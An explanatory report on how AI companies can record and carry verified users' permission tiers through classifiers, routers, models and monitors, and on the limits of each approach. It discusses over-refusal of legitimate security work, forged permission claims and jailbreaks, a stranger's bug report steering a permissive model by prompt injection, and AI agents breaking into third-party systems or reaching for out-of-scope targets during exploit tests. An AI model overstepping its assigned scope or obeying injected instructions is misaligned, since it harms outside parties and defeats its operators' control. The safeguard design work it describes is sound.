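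The tester's software sends the first copy to the approval system. If someone has approved the test, the approval system uses the random key to create a second, short-lived macaroon, called a *discharge*. The tester's software presents both macaroons to the AI company, which recovers the random key from the second copy and uses it to check the discharge. Before sending a discharge, the software must tie it to the original macaroon. Otherwise, a phishing site that received the discharge could reuse it elsewhere.

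This arrangement is only as reliable as the approval system, since a dishonest employer could confirm tests of servers it doesn't own. But the arrangement would replace a general promise made at the time of application with a specific statement about one server on one day, which investigators could later check.

The main drawback for layered safeguards is that checking a macaroon requires *K*, and anyone with *K* can also make new macaroons with no caveats. If the company gave *K* to the classifiers, the router and the monitor, a break-in at any of them would let the attacker forge any tier. The layers could instead ask a central service to check macaroons, but that brings back the lookup. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version without this problem. Macaroons also have no standard, as Madden (2024) pointed out in slides on the subject.

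### Transaction Tokens

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on a format that fits an AI company's internal layers better. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) addresses the common situation in which one outside request sets off a chain of internal services, each of which needs information about who made the request and why. It proposes a short signed record that accompanies the request along the whole chain.

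The record is valid within one *trust domain*, a group of systems under common security controls. Each domain has exactly one token service, though it may run as several copies. When a request arrives from outside, the gateway sends the user's ordinary credential to the token service and states the purpose of the request. The gateway and the token service verify each other's identity. The token service then decides whether this gateway may have a token and what to put in it. It must not grant more than the original credential allowed, and it must refuse if it can't determine what that credential allowed.

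The sample in the draft uses a public-key signature. The token service signs with a private key, and the other services check the signature with the matching public key, which can't create signatures. A compromised classifier could therefore misuse the tokens it received but couldn't create new ones.

Macaroons are more flexible than Transaction Tokens in that a service can add its own restrictions before passing one on. A service that receives a Transaction Token has to pass it on unmodified, though it can ask the token service for a replacement, which may permit less than the original but never more.

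The specification is not yet a standard, and its details could still change. The working group's last call for comments, on draft 08, was due to end on April 10 (IETF, 2026), and draft 11 followed on July 30. The status page for Tulshibagwale and colleagues' draft, last updated on August 21, lists it as having the group's consensus and waiting for a write-up. The target date for submitting it to the IETF's steering group is December 2026.

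### The tester's token, layer by layer

A token for the tester's request might look like the one below. The field names at the left margin come from the draft, but the values and inner fields are invented.

```
{
  "aud":    "ai-company.example",       // trust domain
  "iat":    1796464800,                 // time of issue
  "exp":    1796464920,                 // expires two minutes later
  "txn":    "c41f-77a0",                // unique to this request
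  "sub":    "tester-0412",              // the principal
  "req_wl": "account-gate",             // program that requested the token
  "scope":  "cyber.validate-exploit",   // purpose
  "tctx": {                             // fixed along the whole chain
    "tier":        "red-team",
    "field":       "cyber",
    "operations":  ["write_code", "run_on_test_copy"],
    "prompt_hash": "9be2...41"
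  },
  "rctx": { "authn": "hwk" }            // logged in with a hardware key
}
```

The *prompt hash* is a short fingerprint of the tester's message that changes if even one letter of the message does. The draft doesn't require a prompt hash, but it allows the issuer to include request details that must not change. Without the hash, the token would show only that the tester had permission for something, and a faulty or malicious program could attach it to a different message. Miller and colleagues found this gap in SPKI, an older certificate system that had no secure way to bind a certificate to a message.

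The *account gate* still looks up the tester's tier in the company's database, then exchanges her access key for the token, which is a signed copy of what the database contained at that moment. A company can therefore keep one authoritative record and issue a token from it for each request, so the capability view and the central-record view are less opposed than their advocates sometimes suggest.

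Every later layer checks that the signature is genuine, that the token belongs to this trust domain and that it hasn't expired. The draft then leaves each service to decide whether the token permits the activity.

The *input classifier* can't do any of this, because it only labels and scores text. Pasting the token into its text would be a mistake, since an attacker could type something that looked like a token. The company should instead put a small conventional program around the classifier:

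```
result = classifier(message)

if result.category is forbidden to everyone:    block
if there is no valid token:                     standard safeguards
if hash(message) differs from prompt_hash:      standard safeguards, alert staff
if result.category fits the token's scope:      allow
otherwise:                                      standard safeguards
```

The classifier scores the tester's message the same way it scores anyone else's. The program around it checks the token and decides what to do about the score. Engineers can retrain the classifier without training it on tiers, and they can test the surrounding program like any other software.

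The *router* can use a similar program and keep the tester on the stronger model. The main model can't reliably verify a signature either, so the company's software would have to check the token and write the tier into a part of the input that users can't edit. A signature doesn't make the model act on the tier, so *trained refusal* is as much of a gap here as it was for the database.

The token may expire before the output reaches the *output classifier*, because it lasts two minutes and the model may take longer than that to write and test an exploit. *OAuth Transaction Tokens Best Current Practice*, by Amazon engineer Raut (2026), recommends lifetimes under five minutes, set a reasonable margin above the time that 99% of requests need. If a token expires partway through a request, Raut recommends letting the request fail and having engineers investigate, with no automatic renewal. That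 is sensible for a shopping site, but a model that spends three hours on a penetration test would lose a valid authorization in the middle of the job.

Raut has a separate mechanism for long jobs, a *batch token* that might last from a day to a week. A service can't use it to unlock anything directly, but has to exchange it for a fresh short-lived one each time it resumes work. The token service should check at each exchange whether sensitive permissions still stand. An AI company could have the model's software make this exchange every few minutes, so the tester would keep her access through a long test while a dismissed colleague would lose it at the next exchange.

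The *account monitor* can use the transaction number to connect an exploit to the person, the purpose and the layers that handled it. The draft forbids it to log complete tokens, because someone who read the log could reuse them. The monitor can instead log a hash of the token, or the token's contents without the signature.

### Theft and revocation

According to the draft, a Transaction Token doesn't resist replay. If someone copies the tester's token from a carelessly kept log, it will work until it expires. A layer can store the transaction numbers it has received and reject repeats, but this is difficult when many copies of the layer run at once without shared memory. The prompt hash helps more because it limits the thief to repeating the tester's own request.

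During the last call, a reviewer, Dmitry (2026), raised the idea of limiting a token to particular services. In draft 11, the token's stated audience is still the whole trust domain, so a token taken from the router could be tried on every other layer.

Per-request tokens protect only the path behind the gate, so they don't help if the thief has the tester's ordinary access key. The gate will exchange that key for genuine tokens, and every layer will correctly accept them.

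Miller and colleagues describe a way to end the access a capability gives after it has been handed over, and they call the long-standing claim that this is impossible a myth. Instead of giving Bob a capability for Carol, Alice gives him one for an intermediary that passes his messages on to Carol. To end Bob's access, Alice tells the intermediary to stop. Bob still has his capability, but his messages no longer reach Carol. This works when capabilities are references inside a running system. A signed token works more like a copied key, and Miller and colleagues concede that access is irrevocable under the key model.

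Token systems therefore depend mostly on expiry. After a dismissal, access can last for the age of the record that the token service reads plus the lifetime of the token it issues. If records are at most ten seconds old, as seems achievable with a system like Google's Zanzibar, a two-minute token could outlast the dismissal by 130 seconds. With records up to 15 minutes old, the total would be 17 minutes, and shortening the token's lifetime could remove at most two of them.

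If two minutes is too long for a company, it can have each layer check a list of revoked tokens, but that brings back a lookup at every layer. This may be worthwhile for the most dangerous requests. For the tester's exploit, two minutes of excess access seems an acceptable tradeoff for layers that keep working when the database is briefly unreachable.

### Lost and misplaced tokens

Raut's draft is an individual proposal that the working group hasn't endorsed, but it reports lessons from large deployments. Many of these lessons concern tokens that never arrive. For example, a program may receive a token on one thread and do the work on another, where the token is missing. Raut warns that services can't reliably enforce token-based policies until every request in a chain arrives with a token.

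When a token is lost, the tester loses authorization and sees what looks like an ordinary refusal. Raut proposes that services mark the break with an unsigned *placeholder token* that records which service noticed the loss, which service caused it, and a reason code. The placeholder grants nothing, but it would let an AI company distinguish a verified user whose token was lost from a member of the public, which is hard to do from refusals alone. The company could then tell the tester that the fault was on its side.

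Some of Raut's other advice needs care here because it assumes that a missing token should rarely stop a request. For example, Raut requires a switch that turns tokens off during an emergency without causing errors. At an AI company, using that switch would return every verified user to standard safeguards at once, with no error message to explain why. Raut also describes an intermediate deployment stage in which services check that a token is present but not that its signature is genuine. If the token unlocks exploit development, an attacker could gain access during that stage with a made-up token.

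Keys can cause the same kind of failure. Raut advises services to store the public keys locally, refresh them about once an hour and reject a token immediately if they lack the key for it. When the token service starts signing with a new key, any layer that hasn't fetched it will reject every verified user's token. The usual precaution is to distribute the new key well before using it and accept both keys during the change.

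Raut regards a mix-up between users as the most severe risk. If a bug attaches the tester's token to a stranger's request, the stranger gets her access, and nothing looks wrong because the token is genuine. This could happen at any time, since AI services handle many users' requests at once. The prompt hash would also catch this, because the stranger's message wouldn't match it. But it wouldn't help if the service saved the tester's answer and later gave it to an ordinary user who asked the same question. To prevent that, the service has to file saved answers under the permission as well as the question.

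The tokens are also valid only within the trust domain. If a cloud company runs one of the classifiers on its own systems, it must not accept the AI company's token, and Raut also tells senders to strip tokens from outgoing requests. For such cases, the draft points to a companion specification for carrying authorization between domains, which the steering group had approved by June, according to the IETF's *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026). That specification provides a format for the exchange, but the two companies still have to agree on what "Red Team" permits.

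### Attacks that name nothing

Suppose the nightly program has a narrow token for reproducing reported bugs, with a valid signature and a matching hash. The stranger's bug report can still influence which exploit the model writes, because the program has to show the model the report.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved that this kind of problem is general. They built a small programming language and ran it under two sets of rules. Under access control, a program could obtain a reference to any location, but the system checked its permission when it tried to write there. Under capabilities, a program couldn't obtain a reference it had no right to use. The capability rules were strictly more restrictive, which confirmed Miller and colleagues' argument that the two systems differ.

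The researchers defined a confused-deputy attack exactly by considering each location that an attacker might want to change. A program is safe if, for every such location, the attacker either has no effect on what ends up there or could have written the same value directly. Otherwise, the attacker has used the deputy to do something the attacker couldn't do alone.

Capabilities stop the attack on Hardy's compiler, but they don't stop this two-line program, adapted from the paper:

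```
attacker:   note   := 42
deputy:     record := note
```

The attacker may write to `note` but not to `record`. The deputy may write to `record` and copies the note into it. Every capability check succeeds, because the attacker never mentions `record` and the deputy uses only its own authority. But the attacker has still chosen what the protected record contains. The paper compares this to an attack in which a web server passes a stranger's text into a database.

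The attacker's influence can be less direct. In another example, the deputy writes 41 if the attacker's switch is on and 42 if it is off. The deputy copies nothing from the attacker, but the attacker still determines which number it writes.

Rajani and colleagues do identify conditions under which capabilities prevent every such attack. Roughly, deputies must not start with references to protected locations or find any in memory. They concede that these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes, since a deputy is usually needed because it can reach something its users can't.

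The AI company has to worry about the stranger's exploit whether or not the mistake behind it counts as a confused deputy. A defender of capabilities could fairly argue that it doesn't count. By Karp's account, a deputy is confused when someone else designates the resource, and here the deputy picked `record` itself. On that reading the two-line program is badly written, and Miller and colleagues never promised to prevent bad programs.

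### Tracking where the words came from

Rajani and colleagues address this with *provenance tracking*, which labels each piece of data according to the least trusted source that influenced it. When the deputy reads `note`, the value gets the attacker's label. When the deputy tries to write it to `record`, the system compares the label with the trust that `record` requires and stops the write.

The simpler version tracks only copied data, so it catches the two-line program but misses the switch. The full version also labels the decisions a program makes, so once the deputy has checked the attacker's switch, everything it writes on either branch gets the attacker's label. The researchers proved that full tracking prevents every confused-deputy attack in their language without restricting how people write programs.

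Full tracking takes more computation to run. The paper compares the methods on ten short examples, five with an attack and five without. Full tracking stopped all five attacks, but it also stopped two of the harmless programs. A useful deputy also has to let outsiders influence some of what it does. For instance, a customer's code should affect that customer's bill. The paper therefore lets programmers *endorse* a piece of code, which declares the influence intentional and exempts it from the check.

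In the nightly program, the team's instruction would have the label "team" and the bug report the label "public". Any word of a language model's answer might depend on any word of the report, so a cautious system would have to label the whole answer "public". If public text can never lead to an exploit, the program can't reproduce any of the reported bugs.

The team could have someone read and endorse each report, but then a person would have to be awake, leaving little reason to run the program at night. A better compromise is to have ordinary software extract a few facts from the report, such as the version number and the affected page, and check that each has the expected form. The team's own instruction, with those facts filled in, would then go to the model along with the Red Team token. The stranger could still choose which page the model tested, but the stranger's sentences would never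 reach a model with permission to write exploits.

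## Give verified users a differently trained model

Ordinary software can read a database entry or a signed token and relax a filter, but neither changes the main model's refusals, which it learned in training. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. To change how the main model refuses, a company has to change the training. It can teach one model to behave differently when an approval is present, or train a second model that refuses less and send verified users there.

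Neither would be necessary if the tester could simply tell the model that she has permission.

### Claims of permission

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined how models respond to such claims from people who did have permission. The study used 2,390 messages from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, and responses from three models released in 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Because the competition had sanctioned all of this work, the researchers counted every refusal as a failure to help a legitimate user.

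The models refused 12.2% of the messages overall, from 6.6% for Llama to 19.5% for Claude. The researchers then used software to find messages with a sign of authorization, such as "authorized", "blue team" (the usual name for defenders) or the name of the competition. The models refused 21.8% of those messages and 11.6% of the rest. They were also more likely to refuse messages containing words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" and "payload". Among the messages with such words, they refused 50.0% of those with a sign of authorization and 28.7% of those without one.

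Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons why a claim of permission might backfire. The claim may signal to the model that the request is sensitive. Or the model may have learned to associate such claims with *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around its safeguards, because attackers often pretend to be security researchers. If the second explanation is right, treating these claims as a warning sign is partly justified.

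The best evidence that the claims themselves cause refusals comes from a rewording experiment. Campbell and colleagues had a language model remove the signs of authorization while keeping the technical request, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But the rewording could also change other parts of the message. One student wanted a "sprayer", a program that tries default passwords on many web applications, for a competition try-out "to train our cyber athletes", and Llama refused. In the new version, the program was for a "challenge" and would "enhance our skills", and Llama explained how to write it. Models can also answer the same message differently on a second try, and the researchers don't report sending the original messages again unchanged for comparison.

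The other results have more serious limits. The software counted phrases like "our network" and "competition" as signs of authorization, although neither claims permission. It also overcounted refusals, finding them in 50% of a sample of 200 responses, while human reviewers found them in 35%. Students may have mentioned their permission mainly when their requests sounded dangerous, in which case the request caused both the claim and the refusal. Each conversation was a single message and its reply, so the study can't show what happens when a user explains herself over several turns. The most striking figure is based on very little data. The published rates imply that only about ten messages had both an attack word and a sign of authorization, and that the models refused five of them.

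The study is weak evidence that claims of permission backfire, especially on models two years newer. It is better evidence that a claim didn't reliably help. OpenAI's published tests of its 2026 models compare the access the company grants, not what users claim.

Choosing different words may not help much either. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict which messages the models would refuse. A classifier that used only the presence of attack words or signs of authorization scored 0.572, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used a numerical summary of the whole message's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have responded to how closely a request resembled an attack, and the tester's request for a working exploit closely resembles one.

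A company shouldn't want a user's claim of permission to be enough. If saying "I am authorized" unlocked exploit development for the tester, it would unlock it for anyone else who said it.

### A part of the input that users can't write

A language model receives its input as one sequence of text. The company's software inserts markers to show who supplied each part, and it can prevent users from typing those markers. After the account gate checks the tester's credentials, the software could therefore record her tier by writing "this account has Red Team Access" in a section that only the company controls.

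The model then has to give that section more weight than the user's message. OpenAI already trains its models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, in which system and developer instructions outrank those from users, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Under this hierarchy, if a user types that OpenAI has approved her, that claim still ranks only as a user's message.

A developer's instructions rank higher, but the model can't verify them either. For example, the developer of a security product might write that all its users are authorized testers. The tier should therefore go in a section that neither the developer nor the user can edit.

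To teach the model this distinction, the company could train it on examples like these:

| Company's section | User's message | Behavior to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Red Team Access | Asks for an exploit | Writes it |
| No tier | Asks for an exploit | Applies the standard rules |
| No tier | Asks for an exploit and claims Red Team Access | Applies the standard rules |
| Red Team Access | Asks for a denial-of-service attack | Refuses |

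The third row matters most because, without it, the model might learn to provide exploits wherever the words "Red Team Access" appear. The last row teaches the model that a tier has limits.

OpenAI already does part of this by training one model to behave differently depending on information about the account. It trained GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model it released in September, with an additional refusal boundary that the company can turn on for accounts it considers high-risk. With this boundary on, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests it would otherwise allow. OpenAI also trained Astra to apply stricter limits when the company knows or predicts that a user is under 18.

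But both of these changes make the model stricter, so attackers have no reason to trick Astra into treating them as high-risk. A forged tier, however, would get them more help, so the marking would have to withstand determined attempts to fake it.

OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-ranking instructions in its automated tests. But if one attempt in 10,000 succeeds and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries a thousand times has nearly a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. This estimate is rough because a forged tier might be easier or harder to pass off than the attacks OpenAI used. An account monitor might also cut the attacker off long before the thousandth attempt.

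This risk is the best reason to train a second model. If the public model has never learned a permissive mode, a forged tier cannot activate one. The account gate then controls who gets the permissive model, and because the gate is conventional software, it can check a credential exactly.

### OpenAI's cyber models

OpenAI's line of separate models began in April with GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI made it more permissive and trained it to analyze compiled programs without their source code. The company first offered it to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. It warned that customers whose use it couldn't easily observe might face limits, including those who reached the model through another company's platform.

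GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May and GPT-5.6-Cyber in August. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the newest model in the line, a variant of GPT-6 Astra, on November 5. At first only selected Daybreak Red customers could use the model, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026).

The main evidence that a separate model makes a difference is the August test, in which GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the advanced requests and the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed almost none. OpenAI published one of the test prompts, which asked for a tool to bypass the password prompts on a Mac and decrypt the cookies saved by Chrome. GPT-5.6-Cyber provided the tool. Sol refused with and without Daybreak Blue, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused.

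The prompt contains no information about whose Mac it is or whether the owner has agreed. A penetration tester might need such a tool to show a client what an intruder could steal, but a thief might also need it. In effect, access to GPT-5.6-Cyber serves as the authorization. This approach is supposed to work that way, so the model won't detect many cases in which someone was wrongly given access.

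The test behind the 95.0% figure measures only how often a model completes requests that OpenAI wants approved users to be able to make, so a model that never refused anything could get a perfect score. To find out whether GPT-5.6-Cyber distinguishes a tester's work from a criminal's, OpenAI would also need to report how often the model refuses requests that no tier allows.

The advanced requests are also a poor guide to ordinary security work, as later figures from OpenAI show. The table combines them with the August results:

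| Task | Sol, standard | Sol, Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Advanced requests | 1.5% | 2.0% | not given | 3.5% |

With Daybreak Blue, both models also completed all of the tasks that involved finding, analyzing and patching vulnerabilities.

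If Blue still only removed filters in September, as it had in August, then those filters caused most of the blocks on exploit requests, and Sol's own training would have allowed those requests. In that case, the tester would probably get her exploit from a general model with relaxed filters. She would need the specially trained model if she moved on to chaining exploits or bypassing logins.

This weakens the case for separate models, since most approved defenders don't need one. But for the small group doing the most aggressive work, nothing else OpenAI tested worked nearly as well.

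Specialized training also has drawbacks. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can turn known flaws into working exploits. But it did worse on a test that combined finding vulnerabilities with reporting them, and OpenAI thinks this is because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. Sol also did better on ExploitBench, a harder exploit-writing test, when each model had 300 turns, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit. A tester with access to both models might therefore use GPT-5.6-Cyber to write an exploit and Sol to explain it to her employer.

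### Locking knowledge inside one model

OpenAI's public models can write exploits but refuse to do so for most people. Training a model to refuse doesn't remove the ability, so a successful jailbreak can still bring it out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Sol refused 59% of a set of cyber jailbreaks and Astra refused 91.5%. OpenAI ran these tests without its other safeguards and used prompts designed to defeat earlier models, so ordinary users would succeed much less often than the attackers in the test.

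Wybitul considers a stricter kind of separate model, in which the company would train a public model without any of the dangerous knowledge and reserve a fuller model for verified users. Jailbreaking the public model would then yield nothing useful. Wybitul judges this very robust but impractical, because a company might have to train and maintain dozens of models.

Wybitul instead proposes a single model with removable parts. Each restricted subject would have its own *expert module*, a small section of the network that holds the knowledge of that subject and activates only when needed.

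To build such a model, engineers would first train the original model to forget the restricted subjects. Methods for doing this often hide knowledge without removing it, so the engineers would then train a new model to imitate the altered model's outputs. The new model would have an empty module for each restricted subject, which they would fill using a technique called *gradient routing*.

A neural network consists of a very large number of adjustable values called weights. For each training example, the software calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change every weight to reduce the error. Gradient routing lets an example change only some of the weights. With a single module, for virology, the rule would look like this:

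```
ordinary training:    w  ←  w − η·g
gradient routing:     w  ←  w − η·m·g

virology example:     m = 1 inside the module,  0 elsewhere
any other example:    m = 0 inside the module,  1 elsewhere
```

Here *w* is a weight, *g* is its gradient and *η* is the step size. The mask *m* turns the change on or off. Virology examples can change only the module, so the rest of the network can learn little virology from them.

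When someone asks a question about viral proteins, the model activates the virology module to answer. Software outside the model detects the activation and checks whether the user has the right approval. If not, it blocks the answer. An attacker might try to avoid detection by wording the question so that the module stays inactive, but then the model would lack the knowledge to answer. Wybitul calls this kind of attack self-defeating.

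The idea is elegant because one mechanism would both detect and withhold restricted content. But Wybitul describes the method as entirely theoretical, and the later experiments on modular pretraining tested only a related idea. Wybitul also concedes that some harmful knowledge may consist of pieces that harmless work requires. This seems a bigger problem for computer security than for virology, because a programmer has to understand how someone could exploit a flaw to patch it properly. A module containing everything useful for exploits would also contain much of what the public model needs to write safe code, while a smaller module would leave the public model with enough knowledge to help an attacker.

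A company could instead train a single model to answer restricted requests only when its input contains a secret string, which serves as a credential. Engineers would train it on each restricted request with and without the string, rewarding it for answering the first version and refusing the second. This requires no new kind of network, and in principle one model could learn a different string for each field.

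The string works like a shared password. If the company gave the same string to every verified user, a single leak would open the model to anyone, and the company would have to retrain the model to change the string. Giving each user a personal string would mean retraining whenever someone joined or left. Using a signed token that expires wouldn't be safe either, because the model can't reliably check a digital signature.

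It would be better for the company's software to check the tester's token and add the string itself, so that she never sees it. This works like the protected section of the input, but with a password instead of a plain statement of her tier. The password is harder for a forger to guess, but the knowledge is still in the model, and a jailbreak unrelated to the password might still extract it. An expert module, if it worked, would have an advantage here because ordinary software could disconnect it for all unapproved users.

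### Versions and combinations

Suppose a company has three approval tiers for cybersecurity and one for biology, and approves users for each field separately. Counting no approval as a level, a user can have one of four levels in cybersecurity and one of two in biology, which makes eight combinations. If the company sells three general models, it would need 24 trained variants to cover every combination. With modules, it would need two per model, one for each field, but these would not separate the tiers within a field.

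Each variant also needs its own safety testing. OpenAI evaluated GPT-5.6-Cyber's hacking abilities separately before release, because training a model to refuse less can also make it more capable. The company limits the number of variants by reserving specially trained models for its highest cyber tier and using adjusted safeguards for Daybreak Blue. Anthropic goes further and gives the public and vetted organizations the same underlying model.

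Even a single line of variants can lag behind new releases. GPT-5.5-Cyber reached its first users two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Cyber arrived nine weeks after GPT-6 Astra. During those nine weeks, a Red customer had to choose between GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refused less, and Astra, which was much better at writing exploits. OpenAI also limited access to Astra for advanced security work to a small group of testers at first, and said it expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

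The problem returns with every release. OpenAI's newest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards even for Daybreak Blue customers. This may be a sensible precaution, because a company knows least about a model's dangers when it is new. But attackers can also use new models, or copy techniques others discover with them, so the delay hurts defenders.

### A model's name is not a permission

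Programmers choose a model by putting its name in the request. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* gives the name `gpt-daybreak-red-latest`, an alias that points to GPT-5.6-Cyber by default and that OpenAI can later point to a different model. A request using this name works only if OpenAI has separately approved the account and set up its access.

A model's name, like a file name in Hardy's story, carries no permission. The user names the model she wants, and the company still needs a database entry or a token to decide whether she may have it. Offering separate models therefore still requires methods for recording and carrying a tier, and those methods must now also control access to each model.

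Differently trained models also change only one of the six layers. If the tester reaches GPT-5.6-Cyber and nobody has adjusted the output classifier, the model will write her exploit and the classifier will block it. A smaller risk arises when an alias switches to a new model, which may refuse different things even though the customer's code hasn't changed. OpenAI lets customers avoid this by naming a fixed version.

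The more serious danger is that the wrong request reaches the permissive model. Suppose the tester's team sets the nightly program to use GPT-5.6-Cyber for everything because some of its work requires exploits. A stranger hides an instruction in a bug report. If the same text had gone to Sol with standard safeguards, a filter or the model's training might well have stopped it. Instead, it comes from an account that OpenAI has approved and reaches a model that OpenAI trained specifically to comply with such requests.

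Training can address part of this, because refusing to write exploits is different from staying within an assigned task. OpenAI tested the difference after its AI agents broke into a third party's systems while running ExploitGym. It told models to develop exploits for some of ExploitGym's hardest tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately, so a model can evidently be good at breaking into its assigned target and still leave other systems alone.

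OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope researchers set. This should help if the team specifies the test server and the stranger's instruction names a different one. It may not help if the stranger asks for an exploit against the permitted server and has the program include it in a reply to the bug report. The exploit would be within scope but would go to the wrong person. To stop this, the company would need a safeguard that doesn't relax when the request comes from a verified user's account.

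## Keep some safeguards the same for everyone

Databases, signed tokens and separately trained models all help the safeguard layers treat the same users as verified. This spares a rightly approved tester needless refusals. But if someone steals her key, or the company approved the wrong applicant, every layer relaxes for the wrong person. This is the main reason to have some safeguards that don't relax for verified users.

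### One key for every lock

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) recommends two-key locks where feasible, like those on bank safe-deposit boxes. If different people or programs hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open the lock.

Nuclear engineers apply a similar rule to whole power plants. According to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), the layers of protection must be independent so that a "common cause failure" can't overcome several at once. A flood that disabled both a pump and its backup would be such a failure. An AI company that lets one credential relax every safeguard deliberately builds in the same weakness.

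Suppose four layers can stop misuse, each misses 20% of it, and their misses are independent. All four miss 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of attempts. Now suppose three of them let through anyone with the tester's credential. A thief who has it faces only the fourth layer, so 20% of attempts succeed, 125 times as many.

| Layers that relax | Misuse that gets through | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | – |
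| One | 0.8% | 5 times |
| Two | 4% | 25 times |
| Three | 20% | 125 times |
| All four | 100% | 625 times |

If all four layers were relaxed, all 10,000 of the thief's attempts would succeed. Keeping one layer that ignores the credential would stop 8,000 of them, even with the other three relaxed.

These rates apply to someone who already has the credential. Most attackers will never get one, so total misuse would rise by much less than 125 times.

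### Layers that fail together

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the layers' misses are independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated, which makes using all ten no safer than using one.

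Real safeguards probably fall somewhere in between. If a company builds its classifiers from the same family of models as its chatbot, the two will probably share some mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same errors, especially when they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. More accurate models also had more errors in common.

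*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave 6,000 prompts to seven models, three of them from Google's Gemma family, and recorded which responses were harmful. If the Gemma models had failed independently at their observed rates, we would expect all three to fail on about one prompt. They all failed on at least 61, including 43 on which only the Gemma models failed and 18 on which all seven models did. Some of this overlap arises because some prompts are more dangerous than others. But even if only the 53% of prompts labeled malicious could cause failures, we would expect about four shared failures if the models failed independently.

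Shared instructions can cause shared mistakes too. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats a 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of human programmers. The researchers had various agents write the same missile-defense program, then ran a million test cases on each of the 48 versions that passed a screening. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Similarly, a gap in an AI company's written rules about exploits could affect every classifier trained on those rules.

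Redundancy still helped in that experiment. Grouping the versions in threes and taking a majority vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But the test cases were random, whereas an attacker can keep looking for a request that every layer misses.

Suppose each layer still misses 20% of misuse, but 5% of misuse takes a form that every layer misses, and the remaining misses are independent. The four layers together then miss about 5.1%, over 30 times the original 0.16%. Relaxing three layers still lets through 20%, so the credential increases successful misuse only about fourfold. The 125-fold estimate is therefore probably too high, but only because the ordinary safeguards are weaker than they seemed.

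Whether layers tend to fail together also affects which one to keep at full strength. Dung and Mai argue that researchers choosing methods to make AI systems themselves safe should often prefer one that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it fails more often. Among the tester's layers, the account monitor seems the best one to keep at full strength, because it uses her activity over weeks, while the classifiers mostly judge a single request or answer.

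### What approval doesn't unlock

A classifier that blocked all exploit code regardless of tier would make the tester's approval useless. The companies therefore keep limits that shouldn't interfere with approved work, mainly by blocking whole subjects for everyone.

Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data or devices, physical-world damage and election interference in every cyber tier. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent. A tester's statements can therefore lead to a refusal, even though they can't get her access. This is reasonable, because testers have little reason to falsely claim malicious intent.

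The biology safeguards also stay in place for people with cyber approval. This limit rarely hinders penetration testers, who seldom need help with biological viruses, and it prevents anyone who steals a tester's credential from getting dangerous help with biology too.

Limits within cybersecurity are harder to enforce. For example, Anthropic's Specialized Access covers tests of power grids, but physical damage remains prohibited, and the same exploit might be used either to test a grid or to damage it.

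Usage policies apply to everyone as well. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorization but allows security testing with it. The tester therefore needs no exception, and a thief who uses her account to attack someone else's server breaks the same rule as any other user would. OpenAI has a similar cyber abuse policy, which also covers dual-use work that exceeds the user's permission. A written policy can't stop an exploit, but it gives the company grounds to warn, limit or suspend a user once the company finds out what the user did.

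### Monitoring as a condition of access

To detect misuse, the company usually needs a record of past requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that an attacker can spread work across many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then discarding it isn't enough. Stolen customer credentials are also hard to detect if nobody can look for abnormal behavior.

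Anthropic ties access closely to monitoring. A security team could pass every identity check and still be unable to use its tier on Amazon Bedrock, because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of flagged activity.

Organizations that Anthropic has exempted from data retention on its Fable or Mythos models can still use the cyber tiers, but only for internal work. Anthropic was stricter in April, when its application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded customers with *zero data retention*, under which the AI company doesn't keep their prompts or answers. An exemption affects only the storage and review of past data. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic.

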